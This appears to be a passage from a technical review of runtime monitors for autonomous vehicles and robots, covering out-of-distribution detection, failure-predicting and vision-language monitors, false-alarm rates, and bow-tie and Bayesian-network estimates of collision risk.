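Conformal prediction, the theory behind these p-values, guarantees an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.02, it will do so for at most 2% of familiar images on average, however poor the autoencoder is. The guarantee does not cover missed detections, because it holds even if the autoencoder is useless for detecting unfamiliar images. It also does not cover the driving output, which may be correct on an unfamiliar image or wrong on a familiar one.

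The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Video frames violate this condition because each looks much like the one before. If a harmless road sign gives one frame a p-value of 0.04, the next four frames will probably get about the same value. The martingale then rises to 98 within a quarter of a second, although the car has encountered only one mildly unusual object. Cai and Koutsoukos note that with correlated frames the martingale grows continuously even on familiar data. Their sliding window limits this growth but does not restore the guarantee.

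The autoencoder version is meant to avoid the problem by taking its p-values from several reconstructions of one frame. However, the reconstructions share whatever is odd about that frame, so they are not independent evidence either. In one ordinary test run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, which pushed the martingale up until the car had passed the sign.

One option is to calibrate the alarm threshold on whole runs instead of individual frames. Park and colleagues record how the failure score changes over time in successful robot runs and set a threshold for each moment of the task. If runs are exchangeable, the share of successful runs with any false alarm stays below a chosen limit. That assumption is much more plausible for runs of the same task than for neighbouring frames. The limits in their main tests were 15% to 25% of successful runs, which may be tolerable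 for a robot arm that puts dishes away but would be hard to accept in a car.

Another repair, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the threshold during operation. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict how close a car will come to an obstacle. After each step the monitor updates its permitted error rate:

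δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ is the size of the adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest prediction was outside its error margin and 0 otherwise. Each such error widens the margin. The long-run error rate approaches δ for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not, but the guarantee is weak over short runs. With their settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the theorem guarantees that the error rate after T steps is within 181/T of the target. Their simulated model car drove for at most 200 steps, and over 200 steps this bound allows any error rate. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at 20 steps per second. The method also requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right, which is possible for the distance to a wall but not for a missed pedestrian.

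### The detectors of 2020

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors in 200 simulated runs, each with a starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 runs, the rain exceeded the training range. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, compared with an average test error of 0.56 metres, and the car hit the vehicle ahead. The autoencoder monitor detected all 92 runs with out-of-range rain and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108, depending on its settings. Detection took slightly under a second on average, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about 25 metres.

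These results are good, but they come from very little driving. The one ordinary run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs add up to about 13 minutes. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have a 5% chance of producing none in that time. Processing time also limited the number of redrawings the autoencoder could use. Ten took 37 milliseconds per frame, but twenty took 75, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The faster version needed about 2 milliseconds.

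Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, wanted a monitor that would also indicate what had changed. They used nuScenes, a collection of real driving images, and trained one autoencoder for each condition, for example on daytime images only. A weight β above 1 pushes the autoencoder to record separate features of the scene in separate numbers of the code. The monitor then watches the single number that reacts most to the condition. If the encoder describes that number by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its distance from the standard bell curve is

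D = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. The daytime monitor flagged 95% of night images and 1% of new day images. A monitor trained on light traffic flagged 74% of images with heavy traffic and 10% with light traffic.

Each test set had only 100 images, and the 1% is probably too favourable because the threshold was at the 75th percentile of the training images. About a quarter of those images were above it, and new day images from a wide range of places should exceed it about as often. The pedestrian monitor flagged all crowded scenes and no empty ones, but Sundar and colleagues found that none of their autoencoders could redraw pedestrians. The crowded scenes also had heavy traffic, so the monitor may have reacted to the vehicles.

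### Other signals a monitor can use

Simple image checks need no learned model. Software can detect blur by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. At a sharp edge, where brightness jumps from 0 to 100, the second difference (how much the pixel-to-pixel change itself changes) peaks at 100. If blur spreads the same jump over three steps, the peak falls to about 33. Software can also detect a blocked lens by looking for regions of the image that stay the same while the car moves. These checks are fast and easy to interpret, so they suit problems such as the plastic bag over the lens that function developers worry about. But they respond only to image quality, so they would not flag a kangaroo in good light, even if the system had never been trained on one. A plain white lorry that fills the view can also trigger the blur check.

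An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often a network is wrong under the present conditions. Schneider and colleagues define the uncertainty of a learned component as the likelihood that its output deviates in a particular way from the correct one. The wrapper treats the network as a black box. Engineers group test data by conditions that the car can measure, such as rain, darkness and blur, and count the errors in each group. The wrapper then reports a cautious upper limit on the error rate for the group that matches the current conditions. Suppose the network makes 20 errors on 1,000 clear images and 5 errors on 50 foggy ones. The observed error rates are 2% and 10%, but the upper limits at 95% confidence are about 3% and 20%. The margin is wider for fog because there are only 50 foggy images. A risk calculation can use the upper limit directly, which is an advantage over a strangeness score.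 The limit is valid only if the test images resemble the ones on the road, so the wrapper also needs a check that the car is still in conditions that the tests covered.

Statistical distance measures how far an input lies from the training data in a space of features, the numbers that a network computes from an image. If the training features have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector f is

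d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

A deviation counts as large if the training data vary little in that direction. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a large general-purpose vision network to extract features from images. It models the full distribution of the training features and uses its density at the new image as the measure of familiarity. This single score is meant to detect both new kinds of object and new appearances, such as different lighting.

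A monitor that judges inputs one at a time can miss slow change, such as a lens that gets a little dirtier every day. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, therefore calls for detecting both individual unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. It also describes a detector for ships that predicts the vessel's next state and uses an autoencoder to check whether that state resembles the data it was trained on.

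### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Except for the wrapper, these methods measure how unusual an input is, but an engineer wants to know whether it is dangerous. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network on a standard control problem, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, and then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the changed settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. Cai and Koutsoukos found something similar with painted road lines meant to mislead a learned driving system. Their monitor flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 caused a crash. The images behind the other 36 alarms were unusual, but braking hard in response would have had no benefit.

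The opposite error is worse, because it leaves the car without a warning. Zimmermann and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on ordinary photographs of the kind it had trained on, and it found 64.3% of the people. They then used several monitors to reject images in which the detector had probably missed somebody. They set each monitor's threshold to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The table gives the share of people found in the remaining images.

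| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual types of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Unusual feature directions (ViM) | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The two novelty detectors were almost useless on ordinary photographs, because they scored the images in which YOLOv8 missed people as entirely normal. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on examples of YOLOv8's failures. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision network, and predicts a failure when the two are inconsistent. The novelty detectors were not trained on such examples, so part of the monitor's lead comes from better training data. Another monitor that was trained on the failures but used only DINO's features reached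 69.1%, which suggests that most of the gain comes from comparing the two networks.

Novelty detection did better where novelty caused the failures. On sketches, the novelty detector ViM reached 34.1%, compared with 29.5% for the failure monitor. None of the monitors tested finds people the detector missed. They only reject some images, and the car then has to rely on something else to drive. Even in the ordinary photographs that were accepted, the detector missed about one person in six.

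### Monitors that predict failure

Several groups now skip the question of novelty and train monitors on a system's own failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read the internal numbers of three driving networks in CARLA. The numbers describe other road users, the car itself and the road. For each element i, such as a nearby car, the monitor computes a risk score ℓᵢ, and it combines the N scores as

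g = log( (1/N) ∑ᵢ e^(ℓᵢ) )

Suppose that 19 harmless elements score −4 and one dangerous car scores 3. Their plain average is −3.65, which converts to a warning level of 2.5%. The formula gives about 0, which converts to 50%, so a single dangerous car still raises the warning level when the other elements are harmless.

At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe frames, the monitor warned before 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the driving network. Failures included collisions, running red lights and leaving the route. The warnings came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average, which is enough for automatic braking but short for a human driver. Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes themselves. They also tested a much simpler monitor that checks whether the car's plans and controls change abruptly from moment to moment. When the thresholds were fixed beforehand, the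 simpler monitor did better on one of the three networks, warning before 60% of failures compared with 44% for theirs. Such differences are uncertain because there were only 44 test routes.

Park and colleagues address a practical obstacle to this approach, the lack of labels for when a failure begins. Their monitor for robot arms learns only from whether each run succeeded. It is trained to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones and, within a failed run, to give higher scores after the sharpest rise than before it. In simulation with OpenVLA, the monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on tasks from its training and 83% on new tasks. The accuracy of a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% to 51%, presumably because it scores every new task as unusual, whether or not the robot succeeds. On a real robot arm, Park and colleagues' monitor reached 91% and 97%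 on two sets of new tasks. A density-based novelty method reached 84% on one of these sets, so novelty has some value as a signal. *RC-NF* (2026) uses another density-based score and detects anomalies on a real robot arm within 100 milliseconds.

Training on failures requires collecting examples of them, usually in simulation. A new kind of failure may look nothing like those examples, and a novelty detector can still help in that case.

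### Asking a vision-language model

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar things. For example, a car may react to traffic lights carried on a lorry as if they controlled the road. Researchers call such a scene a semantic anomaly. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, may recognise the situation because it was trained on much more varied material than any driving dataset contains.

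The simplest approach is to compare the camera image with phrases such as "a hazard in the roadway ahead", using CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same feature space. In *Vision and Language* (2026), this raised an alert in every video that contained a hazard, but even the best version raised false alerts in 30% of the normal clips. *ALOOD* (2026) applies the idea to lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and uses CLIP's text features to find unknown objects.

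Larger models can reason about a scene but take longer. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, sped up a model with seven billion parameters about fiftyfold, to half a second per check. A car at 50 km/h covers seven metres in that time. They propose running the model once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software and letting it trigger a safe fallback. However, one common compression method cut the share of anomalies found to 10.6%. In robot tests by Park and colleagues, a vision-language monitor took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, while their own small monitor reached 84% in a thousandth of a second. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise reports that an earlier detector based on features alone outperformed GPT-4, an older language model, at detecting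 failures.

Ships leave more time for detection. At ten knots a vessel moves about five metres per second, so a check every one or two seconds is often enough. The detector in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) works at that rate and found every anomaly in a small test, with about 4% false alarms. The anomalies were artificially added to real images and may be easier to detect than real anomalies.

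Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, check whether the car acted appropriately rather than whether the scene is unusual, because a car can drive correctly or incorrectly in an unusual scene. Their model receives a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it found 77% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, but false alarms on normal clips rose from 7% to 12%. The approach responds well to the objection that novelty does not imply error, but it can make the comparison only after the car has acted, which leaves less time to intervene.

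The raw answers of vision-language models can be badly wrong. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two models on unfamiliar simulated scenarios. Unaided, they recognised about 5% and 39% of the unsafe cases. With a small learned score, calibrated separately on safe and unsafe examples, they recognised 90% and 88%. Calibrating on unsafe examples makes the conformal guarantee apply to missed detections, which is the more valuable kind of guarantee. The guarantee still requires exchangeable data, and the paper acknowledges that correlated video frames violate this condition.

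### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks f frames per second and wrongly flags a share α of them produces

3,600 × f × α

false-alarm frames per hour. At 10 frames per second and 5%, that is 1,800.

Suppose the car would fail once in every 100 hours of driving, and a warning is useful only in the last two seconds before the failure. At 10 frames per second, 100 hours contain 3.6 million frames, of which 20 are in that window. A monitor that flags half of those 20 frames and 5% of the rest gives 10 correct warnings and about 180,000 false ones, so only about one flagged frame in 18,000 precedes a failure. This problem does not show up in the benchmarks because failures are common in them. OpenVLA failed in about half of its simulated runs, so even a mediocre monitor was often right when it raised an alarm.

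In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the raw monitor in *LSRE* (2025) wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A filter that ignores brief fluctuations cut this to 0.98%. At 10 frames per second, that reduces false-alarm frames from about 2,980 an hour to about 350. Flagged frames tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts a second, passengers experience about 35 false alarms an hour, which is still far too many if the car brakes hard each time.

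Monitors have to combine evidence over time, because a stricter threshold alone cannot make false alarms rare enough. Suppose a manufacturer wants at most one false alarm in ten hours. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that judges every frame separately would need a p-value threshold of 1/360,000. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so the monitor would need about 360,000 calibration images. With Cai and Koutsoukos's 2,040 calibration images and 20 frames per second, even a monitor that reacted only to frames stranger than every calibration image would average 35 false alarms an hour. Combining evidence over time helps less than a calculation for independent frames would suggest, because the frames are correlated.

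How the system responds to a false alarm matters as much as how often false alarms occur. A monitor with 35 false alarms an hour is unusable if each one triggers an emergency stop, but it may be acceptable if each one slightly increases the following distance. For their learned driver, Hartsell and colleagues use the monitor's score directly in their risk calculation instead of a yes-or-no alarm. The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on top of the monitors' own running time.

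### How to evaluate a monitor

To judge a monitor, an engineer needs to know what share of the monitored system's failures it warned of, and how early. Testing only whether it can tell night from day, or sketches from photographs, gives little indication of how useful it would be in a car. The results of Liang and colleagues show why thresholds should be fixed before the test, and those of Park and colleagues show why the test should include tasks that the monitor has not trained on.

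The false-alarm rate, in alarms per hour, needs a separate test on long stretches of normal operation. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises at most one false alarm in ten hours, a manufacturer needs about 30 hours of normal driving without a false alarm. That is little for a company with a test fleet, but it is 60 times the normal driving in the LSRE test. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) proposes a single score that combines the share of dangers covered, the burden of false alerts and the warning time. Such a score is useful for ranking monitors, but good coverage can offset a poor false-alarm rate, so the separate figures are still needed.

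A warning also has to lead to a better outcome. Liang and colleagues did not let the monitor change how the car drove, so their experiment measures how many failures came with a warning, but not how many of those failures braking would have prevented. Measuring that requires running the same scenarios with and without the monitor's response and counting the collisions, including any caused by unnecessary braking.

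The newest driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and language and output driving commands. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), evaluations of these models do not yet include out-of-distribution detection during operation, although suitable methods exist.

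## How are monitor readings turned into an estimate of accident risk?

A monitor may detect a blurred camera, heavy rain or an unfamiliar scene, but the added danger depends on the situation. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a dissertation from Vanderbilt University, therefore makes risk estimation a separate step between detecting a broken assumption and choosing a response. For the simulated car in CARLA, Hartsell and colleagues use ReSonAte for this step. It calculates the expected number of collisions per minute from a type of diagram that safety engineers already use.

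### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident develops, with the threats on the left, the top event in the middle and the consequences on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that it combines two older diagrams. A fault tree works back from an event to its causes, and an event tree works forward to its consequences. Preventive barriers stand between the threats and the top event, and mitigation barriers stand between the top event and the consequences.

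*Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026) uses such a diagram for accidents at railway crossings. The top event is a driver's failure to respond to the crossing, and warning signs are among the barriers against it. The diagram also includes escalation factors, conditions that weaken a barrier, such as sunlight or vegetation that hides the sign. In a diagram on paper, these factors are reminders to the analyst, while ReSonAte in effect gives such factors numbers that change during the drive.

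In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) reused ReSonAte to search for dangerous test scenes in CARLA. Their diagram for road obstructions has two threats, vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path. The learned driver comes before the top event in the diagram, and emergency braking comes after it.

### From the diagram to a collision rate

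Suppose that the car meets one stopped vehicle a minute. On a dry road, the learned driver fails to slow down in time in 10% of encounters, and emergency braking fails in 5% of those cases. Rain raises these failure rates to 30% and 20%. These numbers are invented.

| | Dry road | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles per minute | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the learned driver fails | 0.1 | 0.3 |
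| Top events per minute | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability that emergency braking fails | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Collisions per minute | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Rain makes one barrier three times as likely to fail and the other four times as likely, so the collision rate rises twelvefold. An estimate based on either barrier alone would show only a threefold or fourfold rise.

In general, the collision rate in state s is

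λ(s) = ∑ᵢ rᵢ(s) ∏ⱼ qᵢⱼ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the rate at which threat i occurs and qᵢⱼ(s) is the probability that barrier j fails to stop it. The sum runs over all threats. If the car also meets a pedestrian every five minutes, and the two barriers fail against pedestrians with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, pedestrians add 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 collisions a minute. The total on a dry road is then 0.009.

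To convert the rate into the likelihood of at least one collision within time t, ReSonAte uses

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

The formula comes from dividing the time into n short intervals. The chance of avoiding a collision is about 1 − λt/n in one interval and (1 − λt/n)ⁿ in all of them. As the intervals get shorter, the second value approaches e^(−λt), so the likelihood of a collision is 1 − e^(−λt). For stopped vehicles alone, this likelihood is 4.9% for ten minutes on a dry road and 45% for ten minutes in rain. If the rain starts halfway through, λt becomes 5 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.325, and the likelihood is 28%. The calculation assumes that a collision in one interval does not affect the chance of a collision in the next.

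The state s contains the known faults, the environment and the monitors' outputs. In the 2022 version, the threat rates depend on the road and are higher at an intersection than on a side road, and emergency braking depends on the amount of rain and on whether the radar works. The car looks up these values in tables that engineers filled in beforehand using simulated drives.

The learned driver depends on the images. Simple detectors report whether each camera is blurred or blocked, with blocked meaning that a connected black area covers more than 10% of the picture. An autoencoder monitor of the kind that Cai and Koutsoukos built supplies a number m for how unfamiliar the scene is. One factor in the probability that the learned driver succeeds is

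1 − 1/(1 + e^(−0.049(m − 5.754)))

This factor is 0.57 when m is 0, 0.33 when m is 20 and 0.10 when m is 50. The monitor's alarm threshold is 20, but the factor changes only slightly around it, from 0.34 at 19 to 0.32 at 21, so a reading just below the threshold affects the risk estimate almost as much as one just above it.

### Predicted and actual collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimate in 608 simulated runs, in which the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. At that rate, the chance of a collision within one minute is 56%. Such frequent collisions make it possible to check a risk estimate with a few hundred runs, though the rate would be unacceptable for a car on the road.

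ReSonAte's changing estimate matched the outcomes of the runs better than a single fixed collision rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. Log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to what actually happened in each run, and a number closer to zero is better. For example, a model that assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the outcomes of two runs has a log-likelihood of ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −2.3.

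Hartsell and colleagues call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference of logarithms. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, which is overwhelming evidence against a constant collision rate, provided that the runs were independent of each other. That evidence accumulated over 608 runs. On average, ReSonAte gave the observed outcome of each run only about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did, so it is only slightly better at predicting a single drive.

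A fixed rate is also a weak baseline. A model that used only the amount of rain might beat it too, so the comparison does not show how much the bow-tie structure or the image monitors contributed. A fair test must also use different runs from those that supplied the probabilities, since any overlap would make ReSonAte look more accurate than it is. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind the first BMW that lets its driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper requires separate validation data and recommends restricting the development team's access to it.

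ReSonAte's estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision a minute. This may not matter for choosing the safer of two routes, because estimates that are too high for both can still rank them correctly. But if the car stops whenever the estimate passes a fixed limit, it would stop in situations it could have handled.

The follow-up study by Ramakrishna and colleagues also had many scenes with a high estimated risk but few actual infractions. They attribute this to a well-trained learned driver and effective emergency braking. But the estimate already includes the failure probabilities of those two barriers, so it should have been lower if both worked well in these scenes. The evidence is indirect because their risk score counted running stop signs, running red lights and leaving the route as infractions, but not collisions.

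Ramakrishna and colleagues called a scene high-risk if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of their calibration scenes. Under similar conditions, about 5% of new scenes should exceed that threshold, but 66% of the new scenes they chose at random did. The new scenes were evidently much harsher than most of those used to estimate the probabilities, which might explain the error, since estimates are less trustworthy far from the calibration data.

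The high scores were still useful for improving the learned driver. Ramakrishna and colleagues added 50 high-risk scenes to its training data and retrained it, and the number of scenes with infractions fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. The comparison favored the retrained driver because the 80 scenes included some in which the original driver had already failed.

### An underwater vehicle with a weak thruster

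Hartsell and colleagues also applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle. When one of its thrusters degraded, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then reallocated control among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15.

A fault detector alone would have reported the same broken thruster before and after the reallocation. The risk estimate also takes into account how well the vehicle can still manoeuvre, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to continue the mission. Both figures are estimates, though, and do not show whether the reallocation prevented collisions.

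### What the monitors cost

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds because it consists of table lookups, multiplications and a sum. The monitors that supply its inputs took much longer, and lengthened the CARLA car's control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.33 metres in the shorter cycle and 3 metres in the longer one. If braking has to wait for the monitors, the stopping distance grows by up to 2.7 metres, which raises the risk of an accident.

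A simulator can hide this computing time by pausing until the calculation finishes. The simulator in the 2022 study advanced in 50-millisecond steps, so a 217-millisecond cycle would last more than four steps.

Engineers can avoid most of the delay by running the monitors alongside the control loop instead of inside it. The steering and braking commands then update at their full rate, using the latest available risk estimate. A reading that is two tenths of a second old is recent enough for tracking rain, which changes over minutes. It is less reliable when mud has just splashed over a camera, and emergency braking should not wait for any of these estimates. A detector that needs less computation, such as the faster of Cai and Koutsoukos's two monitors, also reduces the delay.

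Monitors that do not process images can take even less computing time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 0.003 milliseconds per step for a monitor that checks the current state of the mission and 0.075 milliseconds for one that predicts whether driving will stay safe. These monitors cannot replace the camera checks because they depend on accurate information about the situation.

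### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently of each other in a given state. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) notes that traditional bow-tie analysis assumes independence even without specifying the state. Making the probabilities depend on the state accounts for some of the dependence between barriers. In the example, rain weakens both barriers, but the car measures the rain and uses the higher failure probability for each, so 0.3 × 0.2 can still be right.

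The rain sensor is essential to this estimate. If it rains 10% of the time and the car has no such sensor, it can only use average failure probabilities, 0.12 for the learned driver and 0.065 for emergency braking. These give 0.0078 collisions a minute, while the true average is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0105. The estimate is about a quarter too low, which may be acceptable in an annual statistic, but during rain the true rate is 0.06, almost eight times the estimate. Werling and colleagues also warn that modelling rain and road friction independently could underestimate the risk.

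A shared cause that no monitor sees is worse, because separate tests of the barriers do not reveal it. Suppose that in 2% of encounters on a dry road, slush thrown up by a lorry covers both the cameras and the radar, and both barriers fail. Engineers who test each barrier separately still find failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, since the slush is included in both figures. In the other 98% of encounters, the failure probabilities are then 0.08/0.98 and 0.03/0.98. The true probability that both barriers fail is

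0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98) × (0.03/0.98) ≈ 0.022

instead of 0.005. The car has more than four times as many collisions as ReSonAte would estimate, and nearly all of them come from a cause that appears nowhere in the diagram.

In a common-cause failure, one root cause disables several components at once. This is a well-known threat in industries that rely on duplicated equipment, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants (Govardhan Rao, 2026). In the hydropower analysis, barriers that look separate on the diagram all depend on one computer network, so an attacker with access to it could weaken several of them together. Cars have similar shared parts, and an attack like the one Gautham and colleagues simulated on a car's internal network would delay the readings for every barrier that used them.

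The assumption is tempting because it saves so much testing. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a car that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. With a small allowance for the limited data, their failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

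p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car to show the same result would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. But suppose something hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once in one of every 10,000 encounters. The failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would have included no such case.

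In its process, BMW tries to justify independence by using sensors that work on different physical principles and training the learned software on separate data. This makes shared failures rarer but does not rule them out. Werling and colleagues also found that the position and speed errors of a camera system remain correlated after they have accounted for the known influences. This is direct evidence that conditioning on the measured state can leave some dependence, although these two errors come from the same sensor and are more closely related than the failures of a camera and a radar. Standard models exist for the remaining dependence, such as the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of a component's failures comes from a cause that also disables the others. β is hard to estimate because it depends on rare failures. Berk et al. (2017) had already pointed out that earlier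 models for planning test drives assumed independent errors, and they included the dependence between sensors in their own model.

The same issue affects how reliable engineers require each barrier to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an emergency braking system with a learned component for taxiing aircraft. The main barrier is the pilot, who watches for signs and slows down near restricted areas. Losing the system's alert therefore counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of one in a thousand flight hours. That rate is reasonable if the pilot and the system fail for different reasons, but too high if a shared cause such as fog can make both fail.

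Hartsell and colleagues consider each barrier in isolation so that the method scales and needs less data. In the example, engineers would need about 100 encounters to observe ten failures of the learned driver and 200 tests to observe ten failures of emergency braking, but around 2,000 encounters to observe ten collisions. The difference grows quickly with more barriers.

An easy safeguard is to calculate the worst case as well. Two barriers can never fail together more often than the more reliable of them fails alone, so in the example the collision rate on a dry road is at most 0.05 a minute, whatever the hidden causes are. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is at least as high as that of an ideal monitor. With respect to shared causes, the figure of 0.05 is cautious in this sense, unlike 0.005. But the second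 barrier hardly lowers the cautious figure, so a car that used only that figure would slow down far more often. A large gap between the two figures is a reasonable signal to look for shared causes, starting with power supplies, networks and anything that can cover several sensors.

### Where a chain of events is too simple

The bow-tie diagram also assumes that events follow each other in one direction and that barriers can only help, but real barriers have side effects. If the learned driver swerves around a stopped vehicle, it prevents this collision but may start another chain of events with oncoming traffic. Emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision with the car behind. The hazard analysis of emergency braking lists "braking although the road is clear" as an unsafe command, but the diagram for obstructions omits it. In ReSonAte's formula, a system that brakes more readily always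 lowers the collision rate, so an engineer who tuned the brakes with this formula alone would make them react to every faint radar echo.

Engineers can draw a separate bow-tie diagram for unnecessary braking and add its collisions to the total. This corrects the total, but the two diagrams then share a component, and changing its settings to lower the risk in one raises the risk in the other. Neither diagram represents that link.

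A chain also reduces each barrier to success or failure. The car in the earlier braking example detected a stopped vehicle at 25 metres, braked too late and hit it at about 25 km/h. In the diagram, emergency braking has failed, exactly as if the car had hit the vehicle at 50 km/h. Yet halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy of the impact. Werling and colleagues avoid such a cut-off for this reason. They describe each sensor by the distance at which it detects the obstacle and then calculate the speed of the collision:

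v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

Here v₀ is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left when the brakes take effect. A computer draws thousands of random combinations of detection distance, speed and other conditions, calculates the collision speed for each and averages the resulting injury probabilities.

In the paper's example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than BMW's results, a car meets a partly blocked lane every 50 hours. Each encounter has a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of causing an injury in the upper two of three severity classes. Multiplying this probability by the encounter rate gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, about ten times the budget, so the engineers would have to improve the design. Like ReSonAte, the method multiplies the frequency of a threat by the probability that it ends badly, but its second factor distinguishes light impacts from severe ones. The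 calculation is meant for the design phase. It needed 100,000 random samples, so a car would need a simplified version to repeat it while driving.

The chain is fast and transparent. If the estimated rate jumps from 0.005 to 0.06, an engineer can trace the change to two numbers and check whether they are right. That is much harder with a simulation of many interacting variables. The chain seems an acceptable simplification for a single hazard with a clear sequence, such as an obstacle ahead. It is much less suitable for a busy junction, because the car's response to one road user changes the danger from the others.

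### Bayesian networks

Recent methods often replace the chain with a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables that updates their probabilities when the system observes some of them. Arrows show which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of any complete combination is

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

where the parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it. In the slush example, the network has a variable for slush with arrows to both barriers. It gives the correct joint failure probability of 0.022, even though the car cannot observe the slush.

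The network can also update its probabilities after a failure. Slush accounts for 0.02 of the learned driver's total failure probability of 0.1, so once the learned driver has failed, the probability of slush rises from 2% to 20%. The probability that emergency braking will fail too rises from 5% to 22%. A car whose emergency brakes have just intervened should therefore be treated as more likely to fail again until someone has checked its sensors. ReSonAte's product of separate probabilities cannot represent this inference, although engineers could add recent interventions to the state by hand. The network's estimates still depend on the 2% figure for slush, and the network helps only if someone thought to include slush, or at least an unnamed shared cause.

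*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies such a network to a simulated group of vehicles that drive close together and read speed limits from traffic signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours of each camera image with those of the training images. The network combines SafeML's result with the predicted speed limit, the vehicle's actual speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors. It assigns the system to one of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component, and each state has a recommended action. A vehicle can therefore receive a warning because the sign reader is unreliable, even if the vehicle's speed and distance look normal.

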